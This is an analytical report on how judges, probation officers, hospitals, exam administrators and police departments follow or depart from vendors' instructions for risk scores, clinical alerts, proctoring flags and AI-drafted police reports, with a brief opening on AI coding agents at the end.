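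Judges' departures from the tools helped some defendants and harmed others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that Virginia's tool would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it, and that their departures reduced this harm. But Virginia's judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and Kentucky's judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites other research in which overrides more often favoured white defendants. An average override rate doesn't show these differences, so an agency that audits overrides should break the figures down by group.

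Stevenson and Doleac think politics explains much of the strictness. Most state judges have to win re-election or reappointment. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after the state adopted a risk tool. The fall suggests that judges' incentives may matter more than the wording of a recommendation, but it doesn't show that judges there followed the scores more closely, because New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at the same time.

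### A limit on overrides

Probation officers get more definite advice than judges. Many in the United States and Canada use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk and needs assessment. MHS, the tool's publisher, says in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that the manual tells officers to keep overrides of the risk level below 10% of cases and to record their reasons. In the COMPAS guide, Northpointe similarly expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the computer does not account for, and encourages them to override it and document why.

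An office that never overrides a score complies with the LS/CMI limit, but under the COMPAS guidance this should concern a supervisor because it may be a sign of automation bias.

| Tool and cases | Advice on departures | Departures found |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, low and moderate risk | Release without a financial bond, unless the judge decides otherwise | About 63% for the median judge |
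| Virginia sentencing, low risk | Divert from jail or prison, unless the judge decides otherwise | About 60% for the median judge |
| LS/CMI, adults in Quebec | Override in under 10% of cases | 4.1% |
| LS/CMI, sexual offences | Override in under 10% of cases | 35% |
| LS/CMI, other offences in the same study | Override in under 10% of cases | 15% |

The Quebec figure comes from Frechette and Lussier's study of 15,744 people who began sentences between 2008 and 2011. MHS summarises this study along with the others. Officers in Quebec stayed well within the limit. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo found the higher rates for sexual and other offences. A study of the youth version of the tool found still higher rates, with overrides for 74% of young people who had committed sexual offences and 41% of those who had committed other offences. Whether officers respect the limit seems to depend a lot on the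 place and the type of offence.

Most overrides raise the risk level, including 76.5% of those in one Quebec study. In another Quebec study, which used the youth version, officers were more likely to raise the level for Black youths than for white ones.

MHS attributes some of this to double counting. An officer who thinks the mental health section understates a client's problems may raise the overall risk level, even though the tool has already counted those problems. MHS advises treating the problem without changing the score.

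### Did overrides improve prediction?

The research that MHS reviews generally found that overrides made predictions worse. In the study by Wormith and colleagues, overrides reduced the tool's accuracy in predicting general, violent and sexual reoffending. MHS has an interest in defending its product's scores, but research on a different tool reached a similar conclusion. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found that overrides did not improve predictions from the tool that US federal probation officers use.

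An invented example shows how well-meant overrides can do this. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people rated as high risk will reoffend, but only 10% of those rated as low risk will. Officers then move 35 low-risk people into the high-risk group because their crimes were alarming. If the tool classified them correctly, three or four will reoffend, and the reoffending rate in the high-risk group falls from 50% to about 40%. The high-risk label becomes less informative, and 35 people get supervision intended for people more likely to reoffend.

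Overrides that make predictions less accurate don't always make decisions worse. An officer may raise a man's risk level because a new offence, though unlikely, would be terrible. Frechette and Lussier found that officers were ten times more likely to raise the risk level of low-risk people who were serving sentences for violent or sexual crimes and had shown a negative attitude, for example by being intimidating. The officers may have been using the override to get closer supervision for people who frightened them, rather than to correct a forecast. If closer supervision prevents a crime, the override will look like a mistake because the data will show no new offence.

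The COMPAS guide also recommends adding a specialised tool for sexual and domestic assault, where details of the current offence matter more. A high override rate for sexual offences could mean that officers are using their own judgement instead of this second tool.

Overriding a faulty score is also the only way an individual officer can guard against it. A Dutch probation officer who always followed OxRec's result would have passed on all of its errors.

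### Why they set the score aside

Court and probation data can show how often people depart from a score and in which direction, but usually not whether they knew the instruction. A Kentucky judge who required bail from a low-risk defendant may have had good information that the tool lacked, or may have forgotten the presumption against bail. The release rate would be the same in either case.

Other research suggests that motives vary widely. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, judges in Virginia differed widely in how well they understood risk assessment and in their attitudes to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines judges' concern for legitimacy, a motive that no override log would record. A score that misrepresents someone's risk can undermine the standing of the judge who uses it.

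Agencies could learn more from the override reasons they already ask officers to record. COMPAS has a field for them, which Northpointe intended supervisors to monitor, and the LS/CMI manual also requires a rationale. Reading a sample would show whether officers were citing circumstances the tool had missed or counting the same problem twice.

Written reasons for overrides would still not reveal departures that leave the score unchanged. In a study that MHS describes, Viglione drew on 1,085 hours of observation and interviews with probation officers. The officers often departed from their training, most commonly by raising the risk level, which an override log would record. They also identified people's needs, as the tool requires, but then did not use them to plan treatment or supervision. The log would not show this, so an officer who did it without changing the score would appear fully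 compliant.

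## Hospital studies and surveys: clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses scores, alerts or suggestions about a patient. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had the condition the software is meant to detect, such as a stroke or an infection, and records the answer alongside the software's output. Researchers can use those records to test the software and to check whether following the vendor's advice made patients safer. The records seldom show whether a doctor relied on the software or had ever seen its instructions. Surveys cover far more hospitals, but they depend on what managers report about their own institutions.

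### Stroke software and the scans it does not flag

Many strokes are caused by a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. Doctors need to find the blockage fast, so the hospital takes a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries, and puts it in a queue for a radiologist to read. Stroke triage software analyses each scan as it arrives and flags those that seem to show a blocked artery, so that the radiologist can read them first. The radiologist still reads the scans without a flag.

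The same error rate does far more harm when doctors use the software for diagnosis than when they use it to sort a queue. Suppose ten scans are waiting and the ninth shows a blockage. If the software flags it, the radiologist reads it first. If the software misses it, the radiologist still reads it, about as late as without the software. But a doctor who takes the missing flag to mean that the arteries are clear, and decides on treatment before anyone has read the scan, can miss a stroke.

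In April 2022, the FDA sent healthcare providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, warning that the software cannot rule out a blockage, that nobody should rely on it for diagnostic decisions, and that it should never replace a radiologist's reading. The agency also told providers to find out which arteries the vendor had designed and tested the product for, because some products don't cover all arteries.

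The agency cited "information from real-world use" suggesting that providers "may not be aware" of the software's intended use. It didn't say how many hospitals, cases or injured patients were involved, or state outright that anyone had used the software to make a diagnosis. The problem could have been limited to a few doctors or widespread. Fierce Biotech, a trade publication, reported at the time that more than 1,000 hospitals were using the platform of one vendor, Viz.ai, so even an uncommon misunderstanding could have affected many patients.

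Using the software for diagnosis, which the vendor did not intend, would not necessarily have been illegal, either. Doctors in the United States may generally use an approved device "off-label", for a purpose its label does not cover, if they judge that this suits the patient. The regulator's letter expressed concern but only made recommendations.

### How much the software misses

In July 2023 the agency added a study to its letter. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst and colleagues, 2023) examined two products, each at a different stroke centre. It compared the software's results with the radiologists' original reports on consecutive scans of patients with suspected strokes. The table shows sensitivity, the share of real blockages that the software found.

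| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the vendor | 97% | 87.8% |
| Found in the internal carotid artery and the first part of the middle cerebral artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Found when the next branches of the middle cerebral artery count too | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Found when all the major arteries near the base of the brain count | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans for which the software gave no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

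In the largest arteries, the product at Hospital B did slightly better than its vendor had reported, and the one at Hospital A did worse. When the researchers counted all the major arteries, each product missed about four in ten blockages. This count is harsh on the products, because the vendor at Hospital A had claimed to assess only the carotid and middle cerebral arteries, but it fairly measures what a doctor would miss by treating every unflagged scan as clear. The scans with no result add to the danger, since a doctor who is only waiting for an alert might mistake them for scans without a blockage.

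Hospital B's vendor did not say which arteries its accuracy figures covered. A hospital trying to follow the FDA's advice might have had to ask the vendor, like hospitals that receive a one-line statement of intended use for their radiology software.

A separate evaluation of Viz.ai's product, *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), found the same pattern. The software detected every blockage at the top of the carotid artery and 93% of those in the first part of the middle cerebral artery, but only 49% in the next branches. The researchers still judged it a useful aid, partly because the great majority of scans it did not flag were clear (a high negative predictive value).

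Software can have a high negative predictive value and still miss many blockages, because most patients in the queue don't have one. In an invented batch of 1,000 scans, 100 show a blockage. The software finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 scans. That leaves 895 unflagged scans, of which 855, or about 96%, are clear. A doctor who habitually trusted the software when it raised no flag would be right almost every time but would still overlook 40 patients with a blockage. Experience would probably strengthen the habit.

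The American College of Radiology (2023), a professional body, described how a doctor might make this mistake. The software's vendors also supply phone apps that send results in close to real time to the doctors deciding on treatment. A result can arrive before any radiologist has checked it and, according to the college, with "minimal to no warning" that it is for triage only. Clearview, by contrast, puts its caution on the face search result.

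Radiologists have an interest in staying part of the process, and the college was describing a potential risk, not counting cases. But the risk is plausible, and it would arise in much the same way as with the emailed face match in Jacksonville. The result goes to the phone of somebody who may never have seen the instructions, which went to the organisation that installed the software. Hospitals also buy the software for its speed, so requiring doctors to wait for the radiologist would lose some of the benefit, especially at night in a hospital with no expert on duty.

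Kunst and colleagues tested the software and did not study how doctors use it. Their figures show how harmful it would be to use these products for diagnosis, but nobody seems to have published how often doctors use them that way.

### A sepsis alert within the recommended range

Misuse can't explain every failure. The best-known hospital example concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, and many hospitals use software to spot patients who are about to develop it. One of the most common products comes from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Epic recommends a threshold of 5 to 8, according to PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction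 Model Compare*.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

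Many of those patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged 183 who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic objected to the test in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the setup a "hypothetical configuration" and said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, because staff might otherwise have missed them.

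Epic was right that the researchers had applied the threshold to past records, so the study does not show how staff responded to real alerts at that setting. Epic also had a point about the 183 patients, because sepsis is often fatal and some hospitals would be willing to check 38 people to treat one of them sooner.

A different threshold would not have fixed the model. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases, and at 6 it already missed two-thirds. The more basic problem was that it ranked patients poorly. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the first higher only 63% of the time, compared with 68% for OxRec on the same measure in the Netherlands. This measure covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold cannot improve the result.

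The setting was within Epic's recommended range, as Jercich noted, and other hospitals used it for live alerts. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that two county emergency departments in Texas ran the model at a threshold of 6 on Epic's recommendation. The alarm was unreliable there even at the recommended threshold, and later researchers list their study among several evaluations that found the model poor at predicting sepsis.

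### Why good settings were not enough

Part of the problem seems to be that the model learned from the actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics, which doctors usually do after noticing signs of infection. An alert that follows the prescription looks correct in the data but gives the doctor little new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of 77,000 patients that pointed to this mismatch between when the model received information and when doctors needed a warning.

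The model also worked much better in some places than in others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of independent tests. In one network of nine hospitals, the model ranked patients correctly between 54% and 72% of the time. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), which are probably the hospitals that most need a warning system.

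Patel and colleagues calculated an average of 65% across all the tests, which covered more than 900,000 patients. Epic had reported 76% to 83% from three sites. Epic's index for predicting when patients will deteriorate did about as well in independent tests (79%) as in Epic's own (80%). Its tool for predicting which patients are near the end of life did worse in independent tests (76%) than in Epic's own (89%). A hospital couldn't have known from Epic's documents which of these figures to trust. It would have had to compare each model's scores with what happened to its own patients.

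In its reply to the Michigan study, Epic advised tuning the model before use. By that standard, a hospital that only picked a threshold from the recommended range had followed just the easy part of the instructions. But the first version was a regression model with fixed weights, so tuning the threshold or the way alerts reached staff would not have changed how it ranked patients. Local tests might have led the hospital to switch the model off.

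### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that it also uses a newer medical definition of sepsis. Epic also changed its advice on settings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) explains that Epic suggested a score of 25 as a starting point for evaluation, after which health systems choose their own threshold by testing locally.

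The largest independent test so far covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the original and updated versions of the model on the same patients. The updated version performed better at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which the original version had not done.

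| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model ranked a sepsis patient higher | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is a good argument for local validation, because no single setting in a manual would have worked equally well at all four sites. A hospital that kept the setting at 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases if its patients resembled Michigan's. If they resembled Emory's, it would have caught more than 60%, but with extra false alarms.

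The last row reflects another Epic recommendation, which is to disregard scores from a patient's first hour at the hospital until a blood count is available, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues did so and left out patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by then. This is sensible, but it means that the 60% in the table is a share of the remaining cases only, equivalent to about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that follows the advice has to watch for the excluded cases by some other means, or run blood counts faster.

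These four health systems followed the vendor's instructions. They all trained the model on their own patients before installing it, and then tested it. They are unusual because they include several large academic centres whose staff study prediction models professionally. Because all four trained the model locally, the results don't show how the new version performs at a hospital that skips this step. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

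By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 were still using the old one. It is unclear whether Epic has told those customers to switch, so they may not be ignoring any instruction. Some may lack the staff or data to train and check a replacement. Still, they were using the old version almost three years after a better one became available and four years after evidence against the old one was published.

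### Who tests the models?

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys every US hospital each year about its information technology. Since 2023 the survey has included questions about predictive models, such as those that forecast sepsis, falls or readmissions.

Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models and that 61% of those users had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that only 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher error rate for one racial group. Hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that got them from their health-records vendor, although a hospital has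 more reason to check a model that was trained elsewhere on other patients.

ONC found that the share of users that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found lower figures among a wider group of users in the same 2024 survey, 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. About a third of the hospitals in this wider group did not carry out any of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation) for most of their models.

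Among hospitals that use models, large ones test them only modestly more than small ones. In 2024, 74% of those with at least 400 beds had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 65% of those with fewer than 100 beds. ONC's figures for 2024 show that belonging to a larger group matters much more than size.

| | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a system |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 37% | 86% |
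| Of those, tested all or most for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Monitored all or most after installation | 38% | 62% |

The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in a system and independent hospitals widened from the first survey to the second. The share that tested for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in a system and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, though the fall may be noise. Independent hospitals often have nobody who could validate a model locally, so an instruction to do so is of little use to them.

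But independent hospitals are also much less likely to use these models. About 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all hospitals in a system used predictive models without having confirmed the accuracy of most of them (a rough estimate from multiplying the figures in the table). Because far more hospitals belong to a system, they make up roughly two-thirds of the hospitals with mostly unconfirmed models, and a programme that helped only small independent hospitals would miss them.

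### What counts as a local test

The survey asked what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A small rural hospital could truthfully answer "all" if its parent company had tested the models at a distant university hospital. This matters because the first sepsis model's accuracy ranged from near chance to moderate within one network. The wording may also explain some of the lead that hospitals in a system have over independent ones.

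Other weaknesses probably make the figures too flattering. Only 58% of hospitals replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and other characteristics, but that can't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had little to report. The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, and in 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy and 21% didn't know how many had been tested for bias. A hospital that tested most of its models also counts as a tester even if it didn't test its sepsis model.

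The survey did not ask hospitals what each vendor had told them to do. Epic expects customers to validate its newer sepsis model locally, but other vendors may not give this advice. A hospital that never tests a model from one of those vendors is neglecting good practice but not ignoring an instruction. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how many hospitals could be following advice to test all their models.

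The amount of software hospitals have to check is growing fast. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, based on a newer survey with a 55% response rate. The share that used generative AI, which writes text, more than doubled in a year to 77%. Hospitals with at least one use for AI had an average of nine. The study does not cover testing, so the 2024 figures on testing are the latest available.

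Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that were using generative AI in 2024 with hospitals that planned to use it within a year. Those that carried out all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the first group than those that carried out one. Thorough testing may slow adoption, or cautious hospitals may both test more and wait longer.

### Thirty alerts for one patient

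A hospital can learn from testing how often its software is wrong, but its staff still have to deal with the errors. Even the improved sepsis model produces mostly false alarms. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, and 24 to 69 alerts to catch one that begins within four hours. If a nurse needs five minutes per alert to check the patient and the chart, 35 alerts take about three hours.

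A high override rate can be reasonable when most alerts are false. At 30 alerts per case, a nurse who examined every patient and never made a mistake would dismiss 29 of them, or 97%. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would miss every case, but the override rate would be only three percentage points higher. A manager who responded to the 97% rate by ordering staff to act on more alerts might make care worse, because patients would get antibiotics they did not need.

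Prescribing software raises the same difficulty, because the overall override rate doesn't show how often doctors were right to dismiss a warning. A doctor is right to dismiss a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years, with regular blood tests and no ill effects, but might use the same click to dismiss one about a serious allergy. To find out which kind of override is common, someone has to judge a sample of dismissed alerts against the patients' charts.

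False alarms also make careless overrides more likely. Someone who has checked 20 patients in a row and found nothing has good reason to expect nothing from the next alert, and would have to ignore that experience to follow an instruction to assess every patient afresh. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total fell substantially, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. They suggest that hospitals also have a nurse screen patients at the bedside or discuss them in a team meeting, which makes human review a scheduled task instead of an interruption.

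A hospital can also use the alert to prompt a smaller step than treatment. Over a patient's whole stay, there is one case of sepsis for every four to eight alerts, because many patients develop sepsis after the 12 hours have passed. That rate is too low to justify giving antibiotics to every patient with an alert, but it may be high enough to justify adding a patient to a watchlist.

Ambient documentation software records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. It was the most common use of AI in Richwine and colleagues' survey, at 73% of hospitals. Reviewing these drafts poses almost the opposite problem to reviewing sepsis alerts, which nurses know are usually wrong. If the drafts are usually right, doctors have less and less reason to read them closely, and an invented symptom does not stand out in a fluent paragraph. Doctors also have to compare the draft with their memory of the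 conversation, perhaps after seeing several other patients. Their signature shows only that they accepted the note. To find out how well doctors check these drafts, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the original recordings, which it can do only if somebody has kept them.

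## Usage data and customer settings: exam monitoring, police reports and AI agents

Vendors of online software can often count how many times customers depart from their instructions, because the software runs on the vendors' own servers. A company that monitors exams can see whether an instructor opened a flagged recording, and a company whose software drafts police reports can see which safeguards each department has turned off. Unlike a list of lawsuits, these records also cover uses that harmed nobody, so they can be used to calculate how often customers depart from the instructions.

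Vendors seldom publish such figures. Amazon wouldn't tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the confidence thresholds its police customers chose. In 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation called on each exam-monitoring company to release statistics on how many recordings people review and how many flags they dismiss. For police reports, most of what is known about customers' settings comes from public records requests and reporters' questions.

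### The flags nobody watched

Exam-monitoring software films students through their webcams during remote exams and flags possible cheating, such as looking away from the screen or talking. According to EFF, ExamSoft's software flagged more than 3,000 people taking the California bar exam, over a third of the candidates. The state bar reviewed the cases and cleared 98% of them, leaving 47 people implicated.

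The bar did what vendors ask of their customers. Proctorio, another monitoring company, told US senators that exam administrators have "the ability and obligation" to analyse the data independently and decide whether anyone cheated. ProctorU used to sell a cheap service on similar terms. Its software flagged the recordings, and its founder, Jarrod Morgan, told Inside Higher Ed that a faculty member was supposed to analyse the results.

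In May 2021 ProctorU (2021) announced that schools and testing bodies were reviewing only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. The company stopped selling monitoring that relied on AI alone and began moving those customers to services with trained human proctors.

People at the company described the figure inconsistently. Scott McFarland, the chief executive, wrote in Times Higher Education that customers reviewed 11% of the sessions ProctorU had recorded, and Inside Higher Ed reported that about 10% of faculty members reviewed the video. If the software recorded 1,000 sessions and flagged 300, reviewing 11% of the flagged sessions would mean watching 33 of them, while reviewing 11% of all recorded sessions would mean watching 110, which could cover more than a third of the flags. The 11% probably refers to flagged sessions, since the company's announcement specifies them and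 Higher Ed Dive reported the figure that way too.

ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicise a low number, because it sells human monitoring and was about to steer colleges away from its cheaper product. The company didn't say in its announcement how many sessions or colleges the analysis covered. But it was admitting that a service it had sold for years didn't work as intended, and it could cite an audit by people who didn't sell monitoring.

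### What the Iowa audit counted

ProctorU said the University of Iowa's auditors had found that faculty reviewed 14% of flagged test sessions. Inside Higher Ed and EFF misreported this as 14% of faculty members. Both versions differ from the local newspaper's account of the audit, *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020), which reports the 14% as a share of alerts in some courses only.

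The auditors looked at online courses that used Proctorio in autumn 2019. A central office at the university had offered to review the alerts for instructors, but 73% of instructors declined. Someone reviewed 14% of the alerts in their courses, while the office reviewed more than 90% in the courses of the 27% who accepted. If all the courses produced similar numbers of alerts, the university's overall review rate was about 35%, which is poor but well above the figure that ProctorU quoted.

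The 14% could mean that one instructor in seven reviewed everything, or that all of them reviewed a few alerts each. An instructor who watched only the recordings of students with suspiciously similar answers would have a low review rate but a sensible method.

The gap between 14% and 90% is more useful than either figure alone, because the software and the university were the same. The main difference was whose job it was to look. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 takes nine hours, or about three and a half minutes per student, and few instructors have a spare working day after each exam. (The comparison isn't perfect, since instructors chose for themselves, and those who cared least about alerts may have been the most likely to decline.)

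The auditors wanted a process to hold instructors accountable for alerts they didn't review. University managers instead had the central office review alerts by default. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) lists consistent review of Proctorio alerts among the main recommendations. By 2022 the board had closed its follow-up of the audit. Neither summary gives a review rate after the change.

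A low review rate can hurt students in two ways. The Iowa auditors worried that cheating would go undetected, while EFF worried about instructors who punish students because of a flag without watching the video. The figures don't support EFF's claim that this was clearly happening, "perhaps the majority of the time", because they count flags that nobody reviewed, and an instructor who never opens the alerts can't punish anyone because of them. McFarland acknowledged well-known cases of teachers wrongly accusing students after misusing AI-only monitoring, but measuring how common these cases are would require counting penalties and checking which ones followed a review.

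To remedy this, ProctorU decided to do the reviewing itself. According to Higher Ed Dive, a ProctorU proctor and one other person would have to verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report. McFarland wrote that instructors get 85% fewer flagged incidents when a proctor is involved and pay more attention to those they do get. EFF feared that teachers would trust flags more, and check them less, once the company had vetted them. Neither cited data on how carefully instructors read the remaining reports.

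Automated flags with instructor review remain in use elsewhere. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* requires instructors at the California university to review flagged activity in context after each exam. This is the deployer's own policy, and it assigns the review to instructors, who mostly didn't do it in Iowa.

### Police reports that start as a machine's draft

Draft One is a program that writes the first version of a police report. Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, introduced it in 2024. The software transcribes only the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative within minutes. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add what the microphone missed and sign a statement that the report matches their recollection.

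Mistakes in the drafts range from trivial to absurd. *AI Witness* (Kelley, 2025) describes a demonstration in Arvada, Colorado, in which an officer took a stolen-car report from an intern playing the victim. The software misspelled the intern's made-up surname, although she had spelled it out, and changed her vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors while a reporter watched. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

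Axon built in one safeguard that departments can't turn off, according to the ACLU (2024). The draft contains blanks with instructions, for example to insert observations of the parking lot, and the officer in Arvada said he couldn't copy the text out until he had removed them. But an officer can delete a blank instead of filling it in, and the safeguard doesn't ensure that anyone has read the rest of the draft.

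Other safeguards are settings that each department controls. Draft One can insert a nonsensical sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel, that the officer has to find and delete. It can add a notice to the finished report that AI helped write it. A department can also restrict which types of incident officers may use the software for.

### What departments switched off

In the spring of 2025, EFF asked dozens of police agencies for their settings, policies and correspondence. Some refused or demanded large fees. Kelley separately asked departments in Colorado about the planted sentences. Together, EFF and Kelley learned how at least one of the two settings was configured at eight agencies.

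| Agency | Planted sentence | Notice of AI use in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Frederick, Colorado | On | Turned off |
| Wheat Ridge, Colorado | On | Unknown |
| Arvada, Colorado | Off | Unknown |
| Westminster, Colorado | Off | Unknown |
| Campbell, California | Unknown | On |
| Lake Havasu City, Arizona | Unknown | Required |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | Unknown | Required |
| Lafayette, Indiana | Unknown | Not required |

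Two of the four agencies whose setting for the planted sentence is known had disabled it, and two of the five whose practice on the notice is known didn't use one. The eight agencies that answered questions are a poor sample of Axon's customers. *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), Marketplace's interview with the journalist Tekendra Parmar about his investigation for Mother Jones, suggests that many departments trying the software don't disclose its use, but it gives no figure.

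The table also shows that departments were selective about safeguards. Frederick kept the check that tests its own officers but dropped the notice telling defence lawyers and the public about the AI. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County went beyond a notice and allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, so a bad draft is less likely to help convict someone.

None of these choices clearly departs from Axon's instructions, since Axon provides the settings. A department that turns off a safeguard is using the product as sold, much as Washington County did when it searched for faces without a threshold. If the safeguards matter, the vendor shares responsibility because it made them optional.

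Axon replied to such criticism that it had built Draft One "with safeguards to make its use visible at every stage", and that clearly identifying AI use promotes public trust. The first claim matches what happened in Palm Beach County, where the records office could find more than 3,000 AI-assisted reports from four months by searching for "Draft One". But police in Lafayette told EFF that they could not list their AI-assisted reports.

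Axon could produce such a list, even when a police department using its software could not. In 2024 a reporter asked Frederick's police department for its AI-assisted reports. The department couldn't isolate them, so it asked Axon. The company first replied that this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy", then said that it tracked the reports internally and sent a spreadsheet.

### Nobody keeps the first draft

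A department's settings show which safeguards it has chosen, but not whether its officers read the drafts. When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, nobody could check this for Draft One by comparing each draft with the report the officer filed, because the program deleted the draft once the officer had copied the text and closed the window.

Axon did this deliberately. A product manager said at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF answered that Axon's software and the officer each write part of the text, unlike an ordinary draft with one author, so a court may need to know which of them wrote a disputed sentence.

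The logs record when an officer requests a draft, signs the statement or changes the settings. From the manuals and records EFF describes, a supervisor could not use the logs to learn how often officers missed the planted sentence about a flying squirrel on a first reading. Because officers should always catch that sentence, a tally of the results would be some of the best evidence on whether people read what a machine has written for them. However, an officer who catches it might still miss a subtler error, such as a misspelled name.

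Better evidence on editing comes from the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. According to Techdirt, the criminologist Ian Adams compared when officers started and filed their reports, at a time when only some of them had Draft One. Those with the software were no faster, because they spent so long removing irrelevant details, fixing errors and adding missing facts. Manchester's officers therefore seem to have reviewed the drafts as the vendor asks. The department dropped the product in 2024.

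That result makes the large time savings reported elsewhere harder to interpret. Arvada's police, who had disabled the planted sentence, said Draft One had made report writing 50% to 60% more efficient. Their officers may get better drafts, type more slowly without help, or edit less. Most officers in Manchester also believed the software saved them time, so Arvada's estimate may be wrong.

Two states have since taken some of these choices away from departments. EFF reports that a 2025 Utah law requires a disclaimer on any police report written partly with AI, and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California's law, from the same year, also requires disclosure and makes departments keep the first draft for judges, defence lawyers and auditors. While the California bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with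 it.

In those states, a police department that turns off the notice breaks the law, even if the vendor's settings allow it. The Utah certificate adds little, since officers were already signing a similar statement for Axon. California's rule on drafts could matter more, because it would let someone measure how much officers change them. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI.

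### AI agents and the approval button

An AI agent is a program that carries out a many-step task by itself. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, where a bad command can delete work or leak private data. A programmer working alone is both deployer and end user. In a company, an administrator can lock some settings for everyone.

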